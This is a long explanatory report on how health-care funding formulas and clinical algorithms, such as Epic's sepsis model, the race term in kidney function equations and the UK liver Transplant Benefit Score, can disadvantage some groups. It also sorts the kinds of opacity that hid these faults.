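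Schpero and Chatterjee (2022), in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*, compared the quarter of counties with the most Black residents (28.6% on average) with the rest (2.5%). The first group received larger disproportionate share payments, with $9 per resident against $4 from Medicare and $52 against $20 from Medicaid. Among counties with similar Medicare payments, those with the most Black residents had 76 more deaths before age 75 per 100,000 people (the average for all counties was 404). The share of residents without insurance was 2.5 percentage points higher, and the share in poor or fair health was 3.6 points higher. Results were much the same among counties with similar Medicaid payments.

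Even an unbiased but noisy formula would produce some such gap, because counties with many Black residents are sicker on average. Schpero and Chatterjee did not check whether equally sick counties got different amounts, and they left out other extra payments to hospitals. Still, a gap of nearly a fifth in early deaths is large, and it is in the direction one would expect from a formula that counts only patients who reach a hospital.

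### England's correction for unmet need

England's health funding formula has the same problem. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, divides most of its budget among integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan and pay for care. The formula gives each board a target share based on how much care its population needs relative to other boards' populations. NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can observe need per head directly, so the formula estimates it from past use of care.

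The largest part of the formula covers general hospital care. Its developers took everyone registered with a family doctor in April 2018 and added up what each person's hospital care cost over the following year. They then looked for characteristics that predicted those costs, such as age, diagnoses from earlier hospital admissions, and conditions in the person's neighborhood. People also use more care when a hospital is close by or has more beds, so the model includes those factors too. In simplified form,

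predicted use = a × (need factors) + b × (supply factors)

To turn this into an estimate of need, NHS England uses each area's own need factors but the national average for supply. Two towns with equally ill residents then get the same estimate, even if people in one use the hospital less because it is an hour away.

This step corrects for missing hospitals but not for people who live near a hospital and don't go. They may distrust doctors, have no time off work or not know that their symptoms matter. The model also doesn't detect an illness from a person's record if they have never been admitted to a hospital for it.

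The developers looked for signs of this in their own results and found them. For some ethnic groups, the model estimated lower need than for White British people of the same age with the same recorded illnesses. No other evidence supported the difference, so NHS England interpreted it as unmet need, raised those groups' estimated need to the White British level and published the decision. The US cost-predicting score went wrong because of a similar pattern, in which some patients used less care than others who were equally sick.

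NHS England also makes a general adjustment, distributing part of the money according to avoidable deaths, which are mostly deaths before 75 from causes that prevention or timely treatment could have averted. A person who dies of untreated heart disease has a death certificate even if they never had a hospital record. NHS England calculates the rate for small areas and gives much greater weight to those with the highest rates. In 2026/27 this adjustment accounts for 10.2% of need in the formula for core services, 15% for family doctors and 5% for specialised services.

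The weight given to avoidable deaths affects how much money an area receives. Suppose a hypothetical area has 0.9% of England's need when estimated from past use, but 1.5% when estimated from avoidable deaths. Its share of the budget would be 0.93% with a weight of 5%, 0.96% with 10.2% and 0.99% with 15%. On a budget of £100 billion, raising the weight from 5% to 15% would give the area an extra £60 million a year.

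No research has established which weight is right, because the data that would settle the question are the missing records. The Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation, the independent committee that advises on the formula, could not make an evidence-based recommendation on how much money the adjustment should move. NHS England left the weights unchanged and calls them a judgement about where extra money can do the most to reduce unmet need.

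The guide also lists other weaknesses. Avoidable deaths may be a poor measure of unmet need among people with mental illness or learning disabilities, and years of research have not produced a better one. The formula counts only people registered with a family doctor, which leaves out many homeless people and Travellers. The committee considered a separate adjustment for them and concluded that, although the data were poor, it would make no material difference to the shares. The hospital model still uses relationships from 2018/19. The formula sets only targets, and NHS England moves each board toward its target gradually to avoid destabilising local services, so an underfunded board can remain so for years.

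Policy Exchange, a British think tank, argued in October 2026 that a fifth of England risks a "rural penalty" of lower funding and less access to doctors, partly because of the funding formulas, according to Latest Health News' *The rural penalty* (2026). The formula does add money for longer ambulance journeys and for nurses' travel between home visits, and £106 million for eight small, remote hospitals. But the committee left rurality out of the formula for family doctors because it could not tell whether rural practices' different workload figures reflected more work or just different habits, which is the usual problem with inferring need from activity.

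In January 2026 Karin Smyth, a health minister, told Parliament that the committee was reviewing how the allocations could do more to reduce health inequalities (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). She expected the review to be finished by autumn.

The English formula may well still underfund some places. But NHS England publishes the spreadsheets and code along with the guide, so a critic can find the 10.2%, argue for another number and calculate who would gain.

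### A deprivation index dominated by house prices

Another way to work around missing records is to ignore medical data and send extra money to poor areas. Medicare has done this with the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks US neighborhoods from 1 (least deprived) to 100 (most deprived). Gopal Singh, a federal health researcher, published the original index in 2003. Amy Kind's team at the University of Wisconsin later updated it and put it online as the Neighborhood Atlas.

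The index combines 17 census measures, including income, poverty, education, unemployment, crowding and home values. Singh weighted them using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the common pattern behind a set of related measures. Such weights are meant for standardized inputs. Standardizing puts dollars and percentages on the same scale by subtracting each measure's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. The Neighborhood Atlas applied the weights to the raw numbers instead.

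If poverty and home value both have a weight of 0.1, a neighborhood where 40% of people are poor gets 3 more points for poverty than one where 10% are. A neighborhood where the typical home is worth $1,000 less gets 100 more points for home value. A small difference in home values therefore outweighs a large difference in poverty.

Two papers in 2023 showed that this had happened in the real index. Stephen Petterson, in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, found that without standardization the index depends almost entirely on two of its 17 measures, home value and family income. Edward Hannan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a paper subtitled *An Overemphasis on Home Value*. In most of the country cheap housing and poverty go together, so the ranking looks plausible. In New York or San Francisco even poor neighborhoods have expensive homes, which most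 residents rent, and the index ranked many of these neighborhoods as well off.

From 2023 this affected spending targets in a Medicare program called ACO REACH. Groups of doctors and hospitals in the program can keep part of the savings if they spend less than the target for their patients. To encourage them to take on disadvantaged patients, Medicare raised the target by $30 a month for each patient in the most deprived tenth and lowered it by $6 for each patient in the less deprived half. It ranked patients by the index, with extra points for those who also had Medicaid. A group that cared for poor tenants in an expensive city could thus have its target lowered, even though the adjustment was meant to support such care. For 2024 Medicare added a second sign of low income to the ranking and also took into account how deprived a neighborhood is compared with others in the same state.

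Kind and two colleagues defended the index in a 2023 Health Affairs Forefront article, whose title calls it the most scientifically validated tool of its kind for health equity policy. They argued mainly that many studies had linked it to people's health, and fewer had done so for the alternatives. That is good reason to think the index measures something real. But an index can predict health well nationwide and still misrank the poor neighborhoods of a few expensive cities, and a payment formula has to rank those correctly too.

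Critics rebuilt the index from census data and showed that a processing step between its 17 inputs and the ranking had made it mainly a measure of house prices. Officials who chose the index from its description could not have known this, because the public list of inputs suggested that poverty and education counted.

### Patients nobody tested

For many diseases, models learn to predict a test result, and developers usually count untested patients as healthy. This is often right, because doctors tend not to test people who seem well. It goes wrong when doctors test sick people in one group less often than sick people in another.

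Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with the same disease, and the test is always correct.

| | Ill | Ill and tested | Ill according to the records | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 80 | 8% |
| Group B | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5% |

The true risk is 10% in both groups. If a clinic offers extra care to people whose predicted risk is above 6%, everyone in group A qualifies and nobody in group B does. The model is perfectly calibrated to the records in both groups, so a calibration check against those records would not reveal the mistake.

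The harm depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. If nothing in its inputs distinguishes them, it learns a rate of 6.5% for everyone. As with the cost models, deleting the group column seldom makes the groups indistinguishable, because other inputs, such as clinic and insurance, also differ between them. If the clinic then tests only the people the model flags, the next set of records will contain even fewer cases from group B.

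In their 2024 paper, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, Trenton Chang, Jenna Wiens and colleagues compared how often Black and White patients were tested in the emergency departments of the University of Michigan's hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They paired each Black patient with a White patient of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and whom staff had judged equally urgent. White patients were about 2 percentage points more likely to get a complete blood count and just under 1 point more likely to get a blood culture, but Black patients were about 2 points more likely to get troponin, a blood test for heart damage.

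These gaps are much smaller than the one in the table, and matching cannot capture everything a doctor noticed about a patient. Some of the extra tests may also have been unnecessary, in which case they would have found little additional disease and hardly affected the records. The troponin result suggests that the same group is not always undertested, so a developer has to check each test that goes into a label.

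Chang and Wiens studied the effect on a model in a second 2024 paper, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. They used simulated data, where they knew who was ill, and a task based on hospital records, identifying patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their method estimates how likely each untested patient is to be ill, instead of counting them all as healthy. It trains the model on those estimates, uses the model to improve them, and repeats. Compared with other methods, this narrowed the difference in accuracy between groups without making the model less accurate overall. The method relies on assumptions about why doctors test some patients and not others, which researchers can seldom verify from real records.

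Missing diagnoses can distort a model's inputs as well as its label. Family history of colorectal cancer, for example, is a standard input for estimating a person's own risk, but it can include only the diagnoses that relatives received and told their family about. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024), Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson found that among 77,836 adults in a study of the southern United States, a reported family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants.

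The researchers then built two risk models, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, which would be first in line for screening. For colorectal cancer in these data, then, leaving race out would have given Black participants lower priority for screening because of gaps in their families' medical histories.

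## Four kinds of opacity

Some of the rules described so far stayed biased because outsiders could not see them, and others stayed biased even though they were public. Few people outside Optum knew what its score predicted, and hospitals would have learned the most important fact about the score if Optum had published the label. The inputs to the Area Deprivation Index were public all along, but the index stayed biased.

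Both rules were opaque, but for different reasons. The usual starting point for classifying opacity is *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), which examines algorithms that sort and rank, such as credit scores and spam filters. It identifies three kinds of opacity, which come from deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful.

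Describing opacity in health care takes four categories. Secrecy means that the owner withholds the rule or facts that people need to judge it, such as its label and test results. Complexity means that even experts with full access cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output. Both come from Burrell. Poor communication, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy, means that the owner has published the rule in a form that the people it affects cannot use, as with the United Kingdom's liver transplant score. The new name puts the duty on the publisher, since patients with liver failure should not need statistical training to learn why they are far down a list. Unexamined design, which is not on Burrell's list, covers a choice that nobody justified on record, questioned, or checked for its effect on different groups.

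The four kinds of opacity differ in what would happen if the owner put every document and line of code online. Experts could begin checking a secret rule. A complex rule would remain unreadable because it consists of millions of numbers. Where the problem is poor communication, patients would gain nothing because the formula is already online. Where the design was unexamined, the documents would contain no good reason for the choice because nobody had worked one out.

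### A secret sepsis alarm

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software in many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The alerts affect how nurses and doctors divide their limited attention. Insurers' coverage tools can be just as secret, and they more directly affect who gets care.

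The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A statistician with the weights could have understood it without much trouble. But Epic kept the model proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it while outsiders knew little about how well it worked.

Epic's own tests put its sepsis model's accuracy at 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on their hospital's patients and got 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and still set off alerts in 18% of hospitalizations, as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according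 to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order adds little. The developer's outcome labels may also have differed from clinical definitions of sepsis. An outsider with the list of inputs and the label's definition could have raised both concerns before any hospital used the model.

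Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, as UCLA's model does, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment, and measured accuracies from 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figure for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, for which the researchers had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

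The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

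*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the second version. A hospital that runs the model can therefore study it. Patients, and researchers who don't work with a customer, have to rely on the tests that hospitals choose to publish.

In the Epic case, poor performance was hidden, but nobody has shown that the model is biased against any group. Wong and colleagues found that its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no clear further pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital system, Dutta and colleagues measured accuracy scores of 0.92 for Black and Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients.

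These checks cannot rule bias out either. A model can rank patients well within each group and still score one group too low overall. Wong and colleagues could count a case of sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their test missed cases that staff overlooked. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is back. Applying this rule removed 30% of sepsis cases from the Michigan data. White patients were slightly more likely than similar Black patients to get that blood count in the emergency departments that Chang, Wiens and colleagues studied, including Michigan's. This gap would affect few people, but hospitals would think to look for it only if they knew about the first-hour rule.

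### The race term in kidney tests

Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, instead of measuring it directly. The result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is roughly how many milliliters of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Under the rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to gain waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or lower. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney.

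For two decades the standard equations also included race. The 1999 equation raised every Black patient's result by 21%, as Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, explain. Its successor, from 2009, raised it by 16%, and a version with a second blood marker, cystatin C, by 8%. For a man with raised creatinine, the 2009 equation was

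eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.69 milligrams per deciliter has an eGFR of 18.0 if the laboratory records him as White and 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9 if it records him as Black. Only the first result is below the limit of 20. A Black patient's eGFR, calculated without the race term, had to fall to 17.3 before the equation with the term reported 20. A Black patient losing two points a year would therefore qualify about 16 months later than a White patient with the same blood tests.

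The equation was published in medical journals, and the limit of 20 was in the network's published rules. But patients and many of their doctors saw only a laboratory report, which often gave the final number and left out the step that had raised it, so this was also a case of poor communication.

The design itself went largely unexamined. The 1999 paper justified the race term with the claim that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons." Muscle produces creatinine, so a muscular person can have more of it in the blood than a less muscular person with equally healthy kidneys. Later equations kept a race term for much the same reason. The scientists who wrote the equations did not set the transplant network's limit, and nobody seems to have been responsible for checking how the two together affected Black patients on the waiting list.

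The race term had a scientific rationale. In the studies used to develop the equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same directly measured kidney function. An equation that doesn't account for this difference underestimates their kidney function. Doctors may then withhold a useful drug, give too low a dose or turn away a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney.

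Critics replied that the early studies included few Black people and that the muscle theory had little evidence. Muscle also varies widely within any group, and a yes-or-no box for race reflects neither a person's ancestry nor their circumstances. When a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology took up the question in 2020, some people thought that removing race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought that including it had been unscientific.

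Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published the race-free equation in 2021, compared estimates with directly measured kidney function and found some support for both sides of the dispute over the race term. The 2009 equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points. Without the race term but otherwise unchanged, it underestimated their function by 7.1 points. The new equation, which the researchers refitted without race, underestimated Black participants' function by 3.6 points and overestimated other participants' function by 3.9. Adding cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, reduced the differences between groups.

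The new equation gives the 50-year-old man 19.1 whatever his race, so he now qualifies if he is Black. If he is White, his estimate is about a point higher than before, so he would have reached the limit slightly sooner under the old equation. The task force recommended the new equation in 2021, and the transplant network has required a race-free calculation since July 27, 2022.

### Giving back waiting time

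The new equation did not restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost under the old one. From January 2023 the network required every kidney program to look for these patients and backdate their waiting time, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out. A patient can qualify with an old laboratory record that gives an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.

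By the end of June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, according to HealthDay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the median gain was 1.7 years, compared with an average wait of three to five years, and that 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then leveled off.

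The study behind these figures found no significant change in the rate for non-Black patients, even though credit moves some patients ahead of others. Growth in the total number of transplants probably limited the effect on them. The total reached a record 28,142 in 2023, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025).

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the network's list contained 274 Black patients to review. The center obtained credit of between one month and 21 years for 109 of them. For another 104, staff could not find a qualifying laboratory result.

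Some patients without a result may not have been harmed by the equation, because they learned of their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others probably had blood tests years earlier at a laboratory whose records the transplant center could not see. When old reports did not include both versions of the eGFR, staff had to use later tests from dialysis, which were less likely to qualify. Centers with more staff could also search more thoroughly, and Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes that use of the credits has varied between centers.

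In February 2026 a court allowed a Black veteran to proceed with a civil rights suit alleging that the United Network for Organ Sharing delayed his transplant by inflating his kidney scores, according to *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026). More and more specialties and institutions are dropping race from their clinical tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (KFF, 2026).

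### Models nobody can follow

The formula for the original US liver score contains four numbers, and a doctor can work out how many points a rise in bilirubin adds. A deep neural network passes its inputs through layers of calculations. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and applies a simple operation to the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Even a small network, with 100 inputs and two layers of 100 units, has about 20,000 weights. The effect of one input on the output depends on the other inputs, and a single weight can seldom be interpreted by itself.

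Deep networks can also work directly from images or free text, without variables designed by people. Abdelqader and colleagues count this ability among the few really new things about medical AI. A developer who publishes the inputs to such a model may list only one, such as "chest X-ray."

Large language models add further difficulties. These networks learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and one model can summarize a patient's chart or compare a treatment request with an insurer's criteria. A small change in the wording of its instructions can change its answer. The model can also write a fluent reason for its decision, but it generates that reason in the same way as any other text, so the reason may not match what drove the decision. Researchers have developed methods for explaining complex models, but these methods also have limits.

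Complexity caused few of the documented allocation scandals. The fault in the kidney equation was a single multiplication, and the Area Deprivation Index lacked a standardization step. HHS allocated relief money according to past revenue. Abdelqader and colleagues write that "the label was the problem" with Optum's algorithm, which accurately did what it was designed to do.

In organ transplantation, complex models have hardly been used outside research. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* (Sharma, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks that have allocated hearts only in simulations. In one simulation, average predicted survival was about 4,700 days when a neural network allocated the hearts, compared with 4,300 when they were allocated by waiting time. The traditional scores use a few inputs, each with a linear effect.

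More complex models are not always more accurate either. In one study in their review, covering 56,477 heart transplants, a neural network and a plain logistic regression both scored 0.66 at predicting death within a year. In another study, a combination of several methods scored 0.76, against 0.69 for logistic regression.

However, the known scandals are a skewed sample. Critics found the faults in the kidney equation and the deprivation index partly because they could redo the arithmetic. A similar fault in a deep network would be harder to find, and few such models have been making allocation decisions for long. Past cases are therefore weak evidence of what will happen if hospitals and insurers hand more of these decisions to language models.

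### Which remedy fits

A single rule can be opaque in several ways. Optum's score was a commercial product, and its users had seldom questioned its label. Disclosing the label would have ended the secrecy, but someone would still have had to compare costs with illness to see the harm. A remedy for the wrong kind of opacity achieves little. The kidney equation was public for two decades while it delayed transplants. Software that explains complex models would not have helped, because anyone could work out the formula on a calculator.

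| Kind of opacity | Who lacks the information | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Patients, regulators and outside researchers, and sometimes the hospital that bought the tool | Epic's first sepsis model | Disclosure of the label, inputs and test results, and access for independent testers |
| Complexity | Everyone, including the developers | Deep networks and language models | A simpler model where it is about as accurate; otherwise explanation methods and audits of the results |
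| Poor communication | Patients and many of their doctors, though specialists can follow the rule | The UK liver score; kidney reports that showed only the finished number | A plain account of how the rule applies to the patient's own case, with each step visible |
| Unexamined design | Everyone, including the owner, until somebody compares results across groups | The race term in kidney equations | A written reason for each choice, and regular audits by group against an independent measure of need |

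## The United Kingdom's liver transplant score

The United Kingdom ranks patients for a new liver using the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular donor liver than without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that manages organ donation, has used the score since March 2018. The formula was never a trade secret, but at least one patient it ranked learned of it by accident. Critics have found two serious problems with it, one affecting younger adults and the other affecting people with liver cancer.

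Before 2018 the agency offered each liver to a transplant center based on where the donor was, and the center chose a patient by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A simple formula called UKELD used a few blood tests to measure the severity of each patient's disease. The new National Liver Offering Scheme matches livers to named patients across the country. It should increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

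The score ranks adults with chronic liver disease or the most common liver cancer for livers from brain-dead donors. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed have priority, and doctors at the nearest center choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped, according to a patient guide from the British Liver Trust, a charity. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 transplanted livers that went to a named patient from the group ranked by the score, excluding the first months of the pandemic. There were 6,623 transplants from deceased donors over the same seven and a half years, so the score directly decided a little over a third of them.

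### Counting days up to five years

The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, among them the donor's age and the patient's latest blood results. Allen and colleagues built two statistical models from the national transplant registry, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. Each starts from a baseline curve, which gives the chance that a standard patient is still alive on each future day, and adjusts it to the individual:

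chance of being alive on day t = B(t)^r, where r = e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

B(t) is the baseline, the x's are the patient's and donor's details, and the b's are weights that the model learned from past patients. If r is 1, the patient's chance of survival equals the baseline. If r is 2 and 80% of standard patients would still be alive on a given day, this patient has a 64% chance of being alive that day, because 0.8² is 0.64.

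Adding up the daily chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period, which cannot exceed about 1,826. The score is the difference between two such totals:

score = expected days with this liver − expected days without a transplant

The agency offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. If that patient's doctors decline it, the offer passes to the next.

Before choosing this design, the developers used patients whose records had not gone into building the models to simulate who would have received livers under each model alone and under the two combined. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and the combined score performed best.

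### Why younger adults score lower

The score does not count anything that happens after five years. In an invented example, two patients aged 30 and 65 have the same blood results. The younger would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 25 years with one, and the older 0.7 years without and 12 years with. The table shows each patient's gain from a transplant, in years, when the calculation stops at different points.

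| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | The 65-year-old |
| 10 | 7.6 | 9.3 | The 65-year-old |
| 15 | 12.6 | 11.3 | The 30-year-old |
| All | 22.6 | 11.3 | The 30-year-old |

Over a lifetime the younger patient gains twice as much. But both would be alive throughout the first five years after a transplant, so the calculated benefit differs only because of how long each would live without one. Extending the limit to ten years does not change the order. Real survival is less certain than this, and some older recipients die within ten years, so the order would probably change at a somewhat shorter limit than in this example. Still, a modest extension might help younger patients less than its supporters hope.

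Predictions for real patients bunch together in the same way. About 85% of recipients survive five years, and doctors put people on the list only if they expect them to live that long after the operation. The first total is close to its maximum for nearly everyone, so the second total decides the ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a score presented as a measure of benefit mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

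Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and other researchers measured the score's effect on different age groups in a modeling study published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in May 2024. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the national list, which requires a UKELD of at least 49. The researchers combined each person's age and blood results with representative made-up values for the other inputs to calculate the score.

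| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores don't exactly match the differences between the two rows above them because the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians.) The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the formulas used in the United States and in the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe, neither of which favors either age group. Their predicted survival differed by 26 days with a transplant and by almost 600 days without one. Three-quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less, while three-quarters of the older ones scored 1,116 or more.

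An older patient with a UKELD below 49, too low to join the list, could score high enough that they would probably be offered a liver. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to score that high.

The study used patients from one unit, filled in part of each profile with synthetic data, and calculated scores without tracking who received a liver. It reliably shows how the formula treats age, but not whether older patients really would die that much sooner. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate.

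### The warning in 2015

A patient group raised this problem through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In comments that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, it wrote that the five-year cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" because it leaves out most of the life they stand to gain. It added that long waits damage young people's careers and chances of having a family.

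The developers chose five years for the practical reason that those data were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. But the label, survival within five years, was very different from the lifetime benefit that the scheme was meant to increase. Nobody seems to have checked publicly how the substitution affected each age group. In a 2024 paper, the developers listed the cap among the score's limitations but did not say that it pushes younger patients down the list. Meanwhile, public explanations of the scheme listed the inputs prominently.

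Those explanations did little to help patients. At the launch, people on the list were told to expect a letter, and PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* listed age, blood results and time on the waiting list as factors in the score. But the British Liver Trust's later guide tells patients that in most cases waiting time does not count.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2023 that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, had come across the score by chance. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary of that investigation, her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. She found that no doctor could override the score and that she had nowhere to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain, staff told her repeatedly that she would not understand.

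### Changing one input

Meredith worked out how the score treated her by using a public online calculator, built by Harrison's team, that takes a patient's details and returns the Transplant Benefit Score. Anyone can enter a set of values, change only the age, and compare the two scores. Patients are most likely to ask how the score works in their own case, and they can find out this way without knowing the formula.

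The calculator has limits. It repeats the official prediction even if that prediction is wrong, and a score alone does not tell a patient how high it must be to get an offer. Changing one value can also produce an unlikely patient, such as someone with failing kidneys and perfect blood results. One person's result does not show how a whole group fares, so the 2024 modeling study ran the calculation on more than 1,800 profiles based on real patients.

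The same kind of test shows the second fault. When liver cancer was added to a patient's details and everything else stayed the same, the original score predicted that the patient would live longer without a transplant. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so cancer patients ranked lower on the list. In its first three years, excluding the months when the ranking was suspended because of the pandemic, the score rarely directed a liver to a patient with cancer. The agency recorded 520 new adult registrations for this cancer in those years, close to a fifth of all non-urgent adult registrations, though these patients could still get livers that doctors allocated locally.

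Reading the weights would not have revealed this, because the developers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, each with its own data and baseline curve. If the baseline chance of surviving a year on the list were 70% without cancer and 90% with it, the same patient could appear more likely to survive with a tumor than without one, even if every weight looked sensible.

The two groups joined the list for different reasons, which probably explains the gap. People without cancer join because their livers are failing, while many people with cancer join because of the tumor and have livers that still work fairly well. The cancer patients may therefore really have survived longer on the list on average, but that average is a bad guide to how a tumor affects a particular patient.

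On October 4, 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights and baseline curves to try to correct the bias against cancer patients, but left the five-year cap in place. The wider medical community learned of the bias the following March, when *The Lancet* published *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter by Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), who all also worked on the later study of age. In April 2025, patient charities were still asking the agency whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

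### The case for the score

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. Patients also lived longer after joining the list.

The agency's figures over a longer period are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died within a year of joining the list or came off it because they had become too ill. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, an improvement in some years but not in others, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

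The score's own contribution to the improvement is unclear, because national sharing of livers began at the same time. A very sick patient in a region with few donors could now receive a liver from anywhere in the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gain came from national sharing or from better estimates of who is about to die. The score's estimate of benefit after transplant can hardly explain the gain, since it barely varies.

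*The Lancet* published two replies to the 2023 letter in July of that year, and the critics responded in Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023), *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay summarizes the replies. Raj and colleagues argued that younger people with cancer tend to have stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and they pointed to the drop in waiting-list deaths. Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, the formula the critics preferred, also has difficulties with cancer patients. Both groups give fair warning against assuming that a simpler score would be neutral, but neither explains why adding a tumor to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen their predicted survival.

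The commenter also points out that the old ranking was a statistical rule. UKELD was fitted to data, as the new score was, but with fewer variables. Few doctors could work out the combined effect of the new score's 28 variables, whereas they could see how a handful of blood tests changed UKELD, and that is a better objection than the number of variables alone.

### A bias or a choice?

As with the US kidney survival score, the answer depends on what "need" means. If need means urgency, a patient with 263 days left has a stronger claim than one with 861, whatever their ages, and a rule that ignored the difference would let more older people die. The British Liver Trust's guide gives the usual reasons for treating the sickest first: fewer people die waiting, most countries do it, patients can understand it, and doctors can predict who is close to death.

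The redistribution toward older patients has some merit on these terms. Harrison and colleagues noted in 2024 that death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages after the scheme started. Critics who call the age effect discrimination have to explain why the earlier arrangement, with its unequal death rates, was fairer.

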